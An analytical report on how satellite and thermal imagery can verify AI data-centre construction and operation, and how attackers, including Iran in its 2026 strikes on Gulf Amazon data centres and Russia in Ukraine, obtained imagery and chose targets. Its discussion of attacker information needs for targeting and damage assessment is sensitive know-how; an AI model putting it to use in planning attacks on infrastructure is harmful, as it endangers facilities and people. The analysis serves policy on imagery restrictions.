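In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking how that power spreads. According to the Federation, they reasoned that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from an image. Both had contributed to a somewhat more favourable earlier assessment, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) considered most data centres easy to spot from above but warned that owners can conceal some of them and that finding one doesn't reveal what runs inside.

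The Federation acknowledges in its study that no picture shows a chip, but argues that pictures can verify visible equipment and construction progress, and can support broad estimates of capacity. This defends using pictures to check buildings, whereas Heim and Pilz doubted that pictures could measure computing power. Their doubt remains justified. At Google's Omaha site, the tenfold spread in Epoch AI's figures comes from assumptions about chips, not from the pictures.

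Many claims about computing capacity can be refuted without measuring it, so the objection goes too far in treating the whole problem as one of measurement. A hall with no roof has no working chips in it, and a gigawatt of chips can't run for long on 350 MW of cooling. Images are therefore much better for catching a company that claims too much than one that claims too little. Khazna and Musk both claimed too much, as companies seeking investors and customers tend to. A party hiding capacity under an agreement would claim too little, and neither Ajman nor Colossus 1 tests whether images can reveal that.

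### Is it running?

The Federation's study divides construction into eight stages, from clearing the ground through foundations, steel and roof to cooling equipment and finally commissioning, when the operator tests the systems and starts them up. Most of the earlier stages alter a large area of ground or roof, so two pictures taken months apart will usually show them. Commissioning happens indoors, and afterwards the outside of the building hardly changes for years. The changes that do appear are easy to misread. Cars show only that staff are on the site. Signs of construction don't prove that a site is idle, since halls at Colossus 1 were already in use while storage containers and building materials lay beside them. Checking operations also costs more, because it requires new pictures, while a history of construction can be pieced together from old ones, many of them free.

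Thermal satellite images should be able to show that a data centre has started up. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors this proof, often days or weeks before the owner announces the start-up. Its only evidence is the image of the Texas bitcoin mine, but showing a start-up would take one image of the site while cold and a later one while warm. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* adds that the company's first satellite took the image before its camera failed, and that SatVu had no satellites in orbit when it published the image.

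SatVu also says that its monitoring works regardless of weather, but cloud blocks thermal images. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) points this out for the free images from the American Landsat satellites, and a sharper infrared camera has the same limitation. SatVu does have an advantage in resolution. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 m wide, so the whole Ajman building, at 100,000 m², would fill about ten of them. At the 3.5 m resolution of SatVu's HotSat-2, it would fill about 8,000, enough to tell one row of chillers from the next.

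Thermal cameras flown closer to the ground provide better tests. When the law centre published its count of 35 turbines in Memphis, the mayor replied that only 15 of them were running. On 24 April 2025 a second flight, with a thermal camera, found more than 30 in operation. *'A different set of rules'*, by Floodlight, a news organisation with no commercial interest in thermal imaging, reports that a thermal drone found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running at Southaven. Turbines are the easy case, however, because their exhaust is far hotter than the air from a cooling unit. A running turbine also shows only that electricity is being generated, not that the chips nearby are using it.

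The evidence for the halls themselves comes from SynMax, which sells such surveys. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* (2026) dates the survey of the hall with the cold cooling units, in New Jersey, to March 2026. The company's own construction model had ruled out any normal opening before 24 December 2025, so it looked for a delay and found one. By contrast, its *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* reports that the heat exchangers of a 200-megawatt hall in Texas were giving off heat on 31 July 2026, a few weeks after the owner, Galaxy Digital, said it had brought the hall online. SynMax has a product to promote, but its surveys still have some value as evidence because they can show either that a hall is running or that it is not.

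All of these flights took place in the United States. Aircraft get closer than satellites and can view a building from the side, but, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, a state can close its airspace to them, while a satellite needs nobody's consent. Thermal imaging has therefore been shown to work mainly where outsiders can also ask to see permits and talk to the neighbours. Nobody except sellers seems to have published a test in which a thermal satellite detected an AI data centre starting up. The closest is the study that tracked the turbine plume at Colossus 2.

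The Ajman and Memphis checks worked because people knew where to look and had a public claim to compare with what they saw. Khazna had given a place, a size and a quarter of the year, and the mayor of Memphis had given a number. There was no such claim about Southaven's turbines, which people noticed because of their noise. The Ajman images are also free and dated, so a reader who doubts that the thin metal lines visible in August 2025 are Khazna's "steel structures" can examine the same images and dispute the interpretation. Drone footage is harder to dispute this way because usually nobody else was flying over the site that day.

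## The 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. A day later, Iranian drones started hitting Gulf data centres owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to banks, shops and government departments. Reuters called it the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. These cloud data centres were much smaller than the largest AI campuses, but the attacks are the best available evidence of how much an attacker depends on satellite images, because Amazon, Iran and outside analysts all left records of what happened.

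### Two days in March

Amazon's status log does not support the many accounts that date all the damage to 1 March, or The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), which puts the strikes before dawn. Two outage-tracking services kept copies of the log, IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) for the United Arab Emirates and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) for Bahrain. Amazon groups its data centres into availability zones, each with one or more buildings, so that one zone can fail without taking the others down. It had three zones in each country. The table gives the log's main entries in UAE time.

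| UAE time | Amazon's log |
|---|---|
| 1 March, about 16:30 | objects hit a data centre in the Emirates and start a fire; firefighters cut the power |
| 1 March, 16:51 | first notice of a problem in the Emirates |
| 2 March, 09:56 | first notice of a problem in Bahrain |
| 2 March, 09:59 | notice of new trouble in the Emirates, soon traced to a second zone |
| 3 March, 04:19 | Amazon attributes the damage in both countries to drones |

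The first strike therefore came in the afternoon. Amazon's log gives the time as 4:30 in the morning because it uses American west-coast time, which probably explains the mistake. On the evening of 1 March Amazon still reported that the other Emirati zones were working normally, so a drone probably hit the second Emirati building the next morning, at about the same time as the strike in Bahrain. This is an inference, because the log records when services failed, not when drones arrived.

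Amazon wrote that drones had directly struck two of its buildings in the Emirates and that one had come down "in close proximity" to a third building, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. On 2 March Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day, but by 30 April it expected them to take several months, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported. In mid-September it announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three Emirati zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

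Assessing damage usually requires a new satellite image, but in March 2026 Amazon's public status log provided much of the information needed. About twenty minutes after the first hit, the log showed a problem in one zone in the Emirates. Five hours after the hit, Amazon reported the fire and the power cut. The next day it explained that its main storage service was failing across the country because two zones were down at once. A satellite image might have shown a burnt roof, but not the storage failure or its cause. On the evening of 3 March, Amazon stopped posting these updates publicly and sent them only to affected customers. It said it made the change because it now understood the first phase of the event better, and didn't mention security. It is unknown whether anyone in Iran was reading the log.

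A status log is also a poor guide to physical damage. Pingoru's copy marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, although most services there were still down in September.

### Why Amazon, and how Iran found it

Two direct hits on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, probably within a day of each other and in zones that the company deliberately keeps apart, are hard to put down to chance. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that the research firm DC Byte had counted 233 data centres in the Gulf, and that only a handful had been affected by the war by 19 March. A single stray hit would not be surprising, since Iran had sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates by September, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.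 The Bahrain strike is weaker evidence of deliberate targeting, because a drone that lands next to a data centre may have been meant for something else.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it ran work for the American military, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, an anonymous summary and a weak source. The legal journal Just Security notes that there is no public information on whether American forces used these particular data centres. However, Amazon is publicly known to be one of four companies that won a large military cloud contract in December 2022. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's name and its known work for the military are enough to explain why the site was chosen, and satellite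 pictures show neither.

How Iran found the buildings is less clear. Chan (2026) notes in *Iran's revenge* that Amazon doesn't normally disclose how many data centres it has. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that such buildings are massive and hard to hide. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centres have an address. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in July 2019, so Iran had more than six years to learn the buildings' locations from a directory, a supplier or anyone who had worked there. A picture of any age could have confirmed the address, but there seems to be no public evidence that Iran used one.

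Iran's wider campaign gives some reason to think that its planners had sources other than satellite images. Reuters counted at least 135 drone and missile attacks on at least 84 infrastructure sites around the Gulf (*Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure*, carried by MarineLink). Some of the targets were under roofs and sunshades, where no satellite could see them, and many had a purpose that only a specialist would recognise. Reuters did not establish how the planners identified these targets, and its finding concerns the campaign as a whole, not the Amazon sites in particular.

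### The target lists

An Iranian list of 29 technology sites in the region appeared in March, and on 31 March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and the Emirati AI company G42. The second list named companies, not locations, so anyone acting on it would still have had to work out which buildings mattered.

The lists show whom Iran wanted to threaten but not how it gathered its information, and anyone with an internet connection could have compiled either of them from corporate websites. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an article published by Iran's Mehr News Agency in autumn 2026, goes through the Gulf states one at a time and describes their AI projects as potential targets in a new round of fighting. It draws on announced investments, partners and planned capacities, such as Microsoft's pledge to spend $15.2 billion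 in the Emirates by 2029. The article is journalism, not a military plan, but without using imagery it arrives at a rough order of importance, which an attacker would need to choose among data centres.

A day after the Guards named the 18 companies, a strike reportedly damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. The country's interior ministry confirmed only that crews were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company" after an Iranian attack, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon declined to comment at the time, but said in its September statement that a second Bahraini zone had failed in April, which makes the report more credible.

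On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's media office denied it the same day, and four days later The Next Web still described the claim as disputed. A recent satellite image would have been very useful to outsiders, who had no public outage log to check the conflicting accounts against.

### "Hidden by Google"

The next threat was against a single site, Stargate UAE, the AI campus that G42 is building near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its intended main user. In a video released on 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Revolutionary Guards promised the site's "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The Next Web calls this the first time that the Guards had singled out a particular installation, but that excludes the March list of 29 sites.

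The video opens on a blurred satellite view of the site and cuts to sharp night-vision footage of the campus. A caption reads, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Many viewers probably concluded that Google had blurred the site on its maps. The Next Web describes the blur but doesn't trace it to Google, and the blur could have at least three causes.

Google or its image supplier may have obscured the site. If so, it was not applying a general rule to Emirati data centres, because Google Earth's pictures of Khazna's building at Ajman were sharp enough to show the steel framing. It may have received a special request to obscure this one site.

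The map may have shown an old image rather than one altered to hide the site. The Emirates unveiled the plan for the campus in May 2025, and a map service keeps showing an image until it has a newer one. An image from before that date would have shown bare desert.

Or the makers of the video may have added the blur for contrast with the sharp footage that follows. They had a motive, since the clip's message is that Iran sees what others can't.

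The public evidence doesn't show which of these is true. A screenshot of Google's map from that week, with the date of the underlying picture, probably would. Until one is found, "hidden by Google" is only Iran's assertion. The night footage can't count as evidence that Iran was watching the site from above, because The Next Web doesn't report who filmed it or when.

Which explanation is right matters little to whether hiding works, because the campus was never a secret. Two weeks before the video, Semafor published a photograph of the construction work that the Emirates' state news agency had released. The site covers about 19 km², or some 190,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 picture, which is more than enough to show where the ground has been cleared. A sharp archive picture of the whole area would have cost about $360 at SkyWatch's starting rate, if the seller was willing to release it.

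Blurring a site on one map service can hide it from people who check no other source, but they are more likely to be curious members of the public than an armed force with missiles. A blurred patch in otherwise sharp desert imagery is also a sign that something is there. If Google did blur the campus, the main effect was to give the Guards something to mention in their video.

Iran had not carried out the threat by 6 April. By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the campus, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources.

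### The July strikes in Bahrain

The war flared up again in July, and American and Iranian forces exchanged fire daily for about two weeks. On 21 July Iranian media reported that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the weapons were cruise missiles. According to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" the target in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction in south-western Iran.

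This time Amazon's log did not help, because its latest entry when W.Media checked was dated 30 April and concerned the Emirates. The Bahrain region had also been unavailable since April and had no customers running on it, so a missile strike there was unlikely to cause a new outage.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards then released high-resolution satellite pictures of heavy damage at two data centres, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar, through the news agency Tasnim. But the pictures came from the party that had fired the missiles and wanted credit for hitting something important. Independent pictures of the same quality were hard to get because Planet Labs and Vantor were limiting their coverage of the region at the American government's request.

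Bloomberg News examined free Sentinel-2 images of the sites. Adam Farrar, a Bloomberg Economics analyst with a background in geospatial intelligence, found signs of damage at both, and the locations and apparent timing matched Iran's images. But Farrar said the Sentinel-2 images gave no "insight into the extent of the damage", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

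Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* adds dates from ACLED, which records armed conflicts. ACLED recorded Iranian strikes on Askar on 18 and 21 July and on Zallaq on 22 and 24 July. The Askar building belongs to Batelco, Bahrain's telephone company, which houses equipment for Amazon there. If the dates are right, the announcement on 21 July that Iran had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure came on the day of a strike on a building where Amazon is a tenant, and before any recorded July strike on Zallaq. Iran may have had other information about what was inside the building, which satellite images could not have supplied.

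### What a 10 m picture can confirm

One pixel of a Sentinel-2 picture covers 100 m² of ground. A hole 5 m across takes up about a fifth of a pixel and at most darkens it slightly. A patch of burnt or missing roof 50 m across fills about 20 pixels and stands out clearly against an earlier picture. Farrar could see damage, which suggests that a fairly large area had changed. The building wasn't necessarily a ruin, because smoke from a small fire can stain a wide roof. Conversely, a missile can enter through a hole too small to see and burn out the hall below.

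The images also give only approximate dates. Sentinel-2 photographs a given place roughly every five days if the sky is clear, while the recorded strikes on each site were two or three days apart. The images can show that damage occurred between two passes, but not which strike caused it. They can separate new damage from old, which mattered in Bahrain because the drones had already caused damage there in the spring. The table applies this to each part of Iran's account.

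| Iran's account | Can Sentinel-2 confirm it? |
|---|---|
| Both sites suffered damage | yes |
| The damage is where Tasnim's pictures show it | yes, to within about a pixel |
| It happened in the second half of July | yes, to within several days |
| Missiles caused it | no |
| The data centres were destroyed | no |
| Amazon's equipment was inside | no |
| The sites supported American military operations | no |

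Clubic's headline goes beyond this evidence by stating that Iran did destroy the data centres, although the article reports Farrar's caution correctly.

The fourth row matters because Reuters found that Gulf governments often blame damage on debris from missiles and drones that their air defences shot down. At 10 m resolution, a fire started by debris looks the same as one started by a warhead. ACLED recorded two strikes at each of two sites, which makes debris an unlikely explanation, but the images alone can't confirm this.

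The Sentinel-2 check was still worth making. Amazon, Bahrain's government communications office, the Pentagon and the American military command for the region all declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Batelco didn't reply, so without the satellite images the public would have had only Iran's claims and pictures. Ars Technica's *Iran struck Amazon data centers again amid widening war, satellites show* (2026) makes the same point about the free images, and notes that the American government had pressed even Europe to restrict pictures of the region.

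Coarse images from a neutral source limit how far a belligerent can falsify its own sharper ones. Iran couldn't have invented a strike on an undamaged building, because anyone could have downloaded the free Sentinel-2 image and seen that the roof was intact. It could still have exaggerated real damage by editing details smaller than one or two Sentinel-2 pixels, and the free image would not have exposed the change. The check also depended, like those at Ajman and Memphis, on a public claim to compare with the image, which a party trying to conceal a strike would not make.

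The free pictures added little for the attacker, Iran, which already had sharper ones of the same damage and could see in them anything Bloomberg's analysis showed about its targets. They were much more useful to outsiders, who had nothing else. An armed group without a supplier of sharp pictures could also gain more than Iran did, since it might learn from a 10 m image that its missile had at least hit the right building.

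No public evidence shows whether Iran struck again because it looked at images after the first attack and found the damage insufficient, or because it had always planned to hit each site twice. The gaps of two and three days between strikes left time to check images, but they fit a plan for two strikes equally well.

Amazon's September statement dates the loss of its Bahrain region to the failures in March and April and doesn't mention July, so it neither confirms nor refutes the July claim. The company said that it had assessed all its damaged infrastructure and exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved. Outsiders can conclude that the Bahrain region is lost for now, but they can't tell how much of the equipment would have been recoverable if the July missiles had missed.

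### Spreading out the targets

The United Arab Emirates was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI complex in response to the attacks, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 11 September 2026). The government was considering several sites around the country instead of a single campus, as well as underground and blast-resistant buildings. Officials have also discussed placing anti-drone defences next to the data centres, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources.

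These measures make sense for a government that assumes Iran knows, or will learn, where its data centres are. Dispersal wouldn't hide much. Splitting 5 gigawatts equally among 20 sites would still put 250 megawatts at each, 25 times the size at which a data centre's cooling plant starts to look too big for an ordinary building. Analysts and attackers could still track such sites from above, but each strike would destroy less. Putting the halls underground would hide them better, although they would still have to release their heat somewhere. Mehr's article points to another limit of any new plan, which is that existing buildings can't be moved.

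Iran's threats continued in late October, when the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments, funds and firms in the region that give money, land or energy to AI companies aiding attacks on Iran (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf was generally going ahead, though insurance costs had risen sharply. Threats against financiers and landlords rely on contracts and ownership records, which satellite images don't show.

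## How attackers have obtained satellite pictures

When Iran's Revolutionary Guards released sharp pictures of the damaged data centres in Bahrain in July 2026, American companies were limiting sales of satellite pictures of the region, so Iran probably had another source. Leaked documents suggest one possible source, a satellite that the Guards had bought from a Chinese company after its launch.

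### The satellite that Iran bought

The Financial Times obtained the documents and reported on them in April 2026. According to its article, republished as The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), the Guards' Aerospace Force agreed in September 2024 to pay about 250 million yuan ($36.6 million) for control of a satellite called TEE-01B. The seller, Earth Eye, offers "in-orbit delivery", in which it launches a satellite from China and hands it to a foreign customer once in orbit. TEE-01B had launched in June 2024, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Using Chinese Satellite to Target US and GCC Countries* (2026).

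The deal also let the Guards use ground stations run by another Chinese company, Emposat, to send commands to the satellite and receive its pictures. Ground stations inside Iran came under attack in 2025 and 2026. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran, told the Financial Times that missiles can easily reach those stations, but an enemy can't simply bomb a Chinese station in another country.

TEE-01B has a resolution of roughly half a metre. The Guards' best earlier satellite, Noor-3, reached about 5 m, according to Iran. A refuelling plane 40 m long spans 80 pixels at half a metre but only eight at 5 m, too few to identify it. The improvement matters much less for watching a data centre. Khazna's building at Ajman would cover about 4,000 pixels even at 5 m, so Iran could have watched a hall of that size with the satellite it already had. The finer resolution helps more in judging damage,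 because a hole 5 m across is smaller than one Noor-3 pixel but covers nearly 80 of TEE-01B's.

The documents include timestamped lists of coordinates, which show that TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there. An armed force would want pictures from the day before and the day after to choose targets and judge damage, but routine daily surveillance would leave the same record. The satellite also photographed a base in Jordan, a container port, a power and desalination plant and one of the world's largest aluminium smelters. The Financial Times doesn't name any data centre among the places photographed, so its report doesn't link TEE-01B to the attacks on Amazon.

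The $36.6 million price suggests that the Guards wanted control as well as pictures. At SkyWatch's starting rate, a new picture of 25 km² costs $725, so the same money would have bought about 50,000 of them. By paying more, the Guards ensured that no American or European seller could refuse their orders or see which places interested them. Emposat presumably still could, so the Guards depended on it instead.

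### Sanctions and denials

China's foreign ministry called the Financial Times report untrue, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases*. The Maritime Executive thought the report came from the newspaper's own investigation, not from an intelligence agency trying to influence opinion. But somebody leaked the documents, and readers can't judge that person's motives.

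Accounts also differ on who built the satellite. The Financial Times names Earth Eye, while Ifri (2026), a French institute for international relations, names Chang Guang, the company behind the Jilin-1 satellites. Both could be partly right if Earth Eye sold a satellite that Chang Guang made. TEE-01B is officially for farming, city mapping, environmental monitoring and disaster relief, but a camera with half-metre resolution would be equally suitable for an air force.

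On 8 May 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on four organisations. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of that day accuses Earth Eye of providing pictures to Iran during the war, and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests. It accuses a third Chinese company, MizarVision, only of publishing images that detailed American military activity. The fourth organisation is the export arm of Iran's defence ministry, so reports that describe all four as suppliers of pictures are wrong. The fact sheet gives no evidence for the accusations and doesn't mention TEE-01B, the sale of a satellite or Emposat. It therefore supports the claim that Earth Eye helped Iran, but not the details in the leaked documents.

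MizarVision is the most unusual of the three because it published its work openly. It posted on Chinese social media what it described as the positions of American aircraft carriers, bombers and fighters, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. The Journal couldn't verify the posts, and MizarVision hasn't disclosed the source of its pictures. In a letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, cited reports that some may have come from Airbus, the European manufacturer. Airbus replied that the letter contained "many inaccuracies" about its business. If those reports are right, a Chinese company was giving away analysis of pictures taken by a European one, and sanctions on Chinese satellite operators would not stop that.

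The department added an Iranian firm, Dadenegar, in August. According to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 24 August, Dadenegar helped Iran's military to choose targets and assess damage, and used commercial Chinese satellite pictures "for some of these efforts", which implies that it had other sources for the rest. In the same document, the State Department accuses the Guards' cyber command of obtaining information about American forces, which helped with targeting.

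By then there was reason to doubt that the May sanctions had worked. On 17 July Iranian missiles killed three American soldiers at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained sharp pictures of the base from Chinese sources both before and after the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. The officials wouldn't name the companies and did not accuse the Chinese government, but The Space Review states that China itself bought some of the commercial pictures and supplied them to Iran. Chinese officials rejected the allegation and asked for evidence.

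The American government has been inconsistent about how much the pictures mattered. In May the State Department said they enabled Iranian strikes. In September a White House official told the Wall Street Journal that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. Both claims serve the government's interests, since the first helps to justify sanctions and the second avoids a quarrel shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Anonymous officials told the newspaper that Iran's accuracy seemed to improve over the summer. Analysts it consulted thought that satellite pictures were probably one of several sources, along with spies and Russian help.

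Recent pictures matter most when the target moves. Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) summarises a report that Chinese data improved Iran's ability to track ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Chinese state media claim that Chang Guang's satellites can pass over a place up to 40 times a day, or once every 36 minutes. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 17 km in that time. Data centres don't move, so evidence from ships and aircraft is a poor guide to what their attackers need.

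Business Today later summarised CNBC's review of documents from Tesari, a private intelligence firm. According to that summary, Chang Guang's scientists had used 16 Nvidia A800 chips, a model designed to comply with earlier American export limits, to train software that picks out aircraft, warships and military sites in Jilin-1 pictures. CNBC could not establish whether anyone had used this software on the pictures from March, and China's foreign ministry again denied any link to the strikes. The reporting therefore adds little to the evidence that Iran received Chinese pictures. It does suggest that a shortage of trained analysts is no longer much of an obstacle, since a small company could obtain 16 chips.

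### Orders before Russian strikes on Ukraine

Russia is suspected of using pictures from American satellite companies to plan strikes on Ukraine. In 2024 The Atlantic reported that somebody had repeatedly ordered pictures of Ukrainian sites from these companies shortly before Russian missiles hit them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian insider suggests Russia’s precision strikes rely on US satellite imagery* summarises the examples. American companies received at least nine requests for pictures of a remote airfield near Myrhorod in the week before 2 April 2022, and Russia later attacked it. Somebody also ordered pictures of an armour factory in Lviv before a strike in March 2022. In some cases somebody ordered more pictures after the attack, possibly to see the damage.

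Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, said her ministry's experts suspected Russia of buying satellite pictures through intermediaries that do business with Western sellers. Maxar, now called Vantor, said it had stopped dealing with Russian customers in March 2022 and had since tightened its controls on pictures of Ukraine. Planet said it had reviewed the orders placed before strikes and found no evidence of misuse. Neither company disclosed whether it had ever suspected a particular customer of being a Russian front.

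Molfar, a Ukrainian firm that investigates open sources, then looked for the pattern in a larger sample of 321 Russian missile strikes between 24 February and 31 December 2022 in areas away from the fighting. In 277 cases, or 86 per cent, somebody had ordered pictures of the exact location a few days earlier, according to Euromaidan Press (2024). The average gap between order and strike was two to three days. Molfar regards this as clear evidence that the pictures and the strikes are connected.

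The figure looks overwhelming, but its meaning depends on how often people order pictures of such places when no strike follows. Suppose that sites of this kind attract an average of two orders in any period of a few days, and that the orders arrive at random. The chance of at least one order in the days before a strike is then

1 − e⁻² = 0.86

which is the share that Molfar found. Two orders may be too many for a quiet factory, but not necessarily for a military airfield in 2022, when governments, newspapers and aid organisations were all buying pictures of Ukraine. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to compare the sites with similar ones that Russia didn't attack, and with the same sites in quiet weeks. The nine requests for Myrhorod are better evidence than the total, because nine in one week is a lot for a remote airfield.

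An unusual burst of orders doesn't identify the buyer, since a Western intelligence agency that expected an attack on Myrhorod would also have wanted pictures of it. Molfar's inquiries among intermediaries established only that cooperation between Russians and companies reselling Maxar's pictures was possible, according to its findings on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. Jack O'Connor, a geospatial intelligence expert whom The Atlantic consulted, thought the data supported the Ukrainian suspicion but couldn't prove that the orders had led to the strikes. The companies' customer records might show who the buyer was, unless the buyer used a respectable reseller to conceal its identity.

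For Iran, there isn't even a correlation of this kind. CJR's *Blind Spots* (May 2026) found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American seller, and no obvious reason why they would. By then, Iran had released pictures of more than a hundred successful strikes. The Washington Post compared these with older Planet pictures and coarser European ones, and found them genuine. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, concluded that Iran had "actually quite good targeting of their own".

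Buyers can use intermediaries, so the lack of evidence that Iran bought pictures from American companies is only weak evidence that it didn't. It is more convincing because Iran has a half-metre satellite and willing Chinese suppliers. Iran would gain little from placing a disguised order with an American company, which might trace the order or warn the American military. Russia had a better reason to take that risk in 2022 because it had fewer good satellites than its war required.

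### Attackers without a state behind them

Terrorists and other small groups can't buy a satellite, so public information ought to matter more to them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies began removing maps and data from their websites for this reason, often in a hurry. *Mapping the Risks* (2004), written by the research organisation RAND for the government's mapping and imagery agency, studied whether these removals made sense.

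The researchers first imagined a series of attacks on American infrastructure, military sites and landmarks, and noted what information each would require. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 federal offices and programmes that published geographical information. From these they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. For comparison, they examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and local authorities.

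| RAND's question about the 629 datasets | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Could an attacker find it useful? | under 6% | at most 37 |
| Is it useful and also hard to find elsewhere? | under 1% | at most 6 |
| Would an attack be impossible without it? | none | 0 |

Agencies had already withdrawn the handful of datasets in the second row. RAND's 2004 press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*, applies the figure of under 1 per cent to federal websites and databases in general, although the researchers had chosen the most suspicious ones to study. The true share is therefore probably lower, but the total number of sensitive datasets could be well above six. The study itself is more careful and states that its results don't rule out some special benefit to an attacker.

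RAND's explanation for the low numbers is more useful today than the numbers themselves. Attackers had many sources for choosing and locating a target, so removing one achieved little. Public sources had little information for planning the attack itself, such as a site's internal layout and current security practices. Attackers who needed it usually visited the site or consulted somebody who knew that kind of facility. They could also change the target or the method to suit what they knew. RAND concluded that public geographical data was probably not their first choice.

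It proposed three tests for deciding whether to restrict a source: whether an attacker would find it useful, whether the same information is easy to get elsewhere, and whether the gain in security outweighs the harm to everyone else. The second test is weak if an agency applies it to one source at a time. If five websites publish the same address, the agency would restrict none of them, because the address would always be available from the other four. This is harmless for the address of a data centre, since nobody could suppress all the copies anyway. But for a picture that only two or three companies can take, an agency would need to consider all the sellers together.

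Satellite pictures have become much sharper and more frequent since 2004, but this makes little difference to finding a building. RAND had already concluded that even medium-resolution data could meet targeting needs. The bigger change is that a customer can now order a picture of a site for a few hundred dollars and may have it within a day. This gives a distant attacker some of the information that the attackers RAND considered could get only by visiting the site. The picture still doesn't show who guards the building or what would happen to a company's services if one hall failed.

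RAND's study also did not examine whether somebody could combine harmless pieces of information into a sensitive whole. Epoch AI's database is such a combination. Its ranking of sites by computing capacity might pass RAND's test of uniqueness even though the addresses in it would not, so in this respect the 2004 finding can't simply be applied to data centres.

### The plot against an Amazon data centre in Virginia

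In April 2021, the FBI arrested Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan acting alone, after he tried to obtain explosives to attack an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He pleaded guilty in June and received a ten-year sentence. According to the US Justice Department, somebody had alerted the FBI to his posts on a militia website, and the supposed supplier of the explosives was an undercover FBI employee.

Pendley had drawn a map of the site by hand. A new satellite picture would hardly have improved it, whatever he copied it from. Delaying new pictures by two weeks or banning their sale would not have hindered him, because old ones were free on any map website.

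He also believed that the attack would knock out about 70 per cent of the internet. Amazon spreads its services over many buildings, so losing one does much less harm than that, and satellite pictures would not have corrected his mistake. The plot failed because a member of the public reported him. A single failed plot is weak evidence of what a more competent group would need, but it fits RAND's view that attackers make do with whatever they can find.

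### Who would lose access, and who needs the pictures

A restriction on new American pictures would affect these attackers in very different ways. The entries in the table are inferences from the cases above, assuming that the target is a data centre and that free European pictures and old archive pictures stay available.

| Attacker | Would it lose access? | What would it need new, sharp pictures for? |
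|---|---|---|
| State with good satellites of its own | no | damage, from its own satellites |
| State with a foreign supplier, such as Iran | no, unless the supplier also stops | damage |
| State buying secretly through resellers, as Ukraine suspects of Russia | partly; it would have to find other sellers | damage and recent changes |
| Armed group with a state sponsor, such as Yemen's Houthis | no, while the sponsor or its suppliers help | damage |
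| Armed group without a sponsor | largely, if other countries' sellers also refuse it | damage and recent changes |
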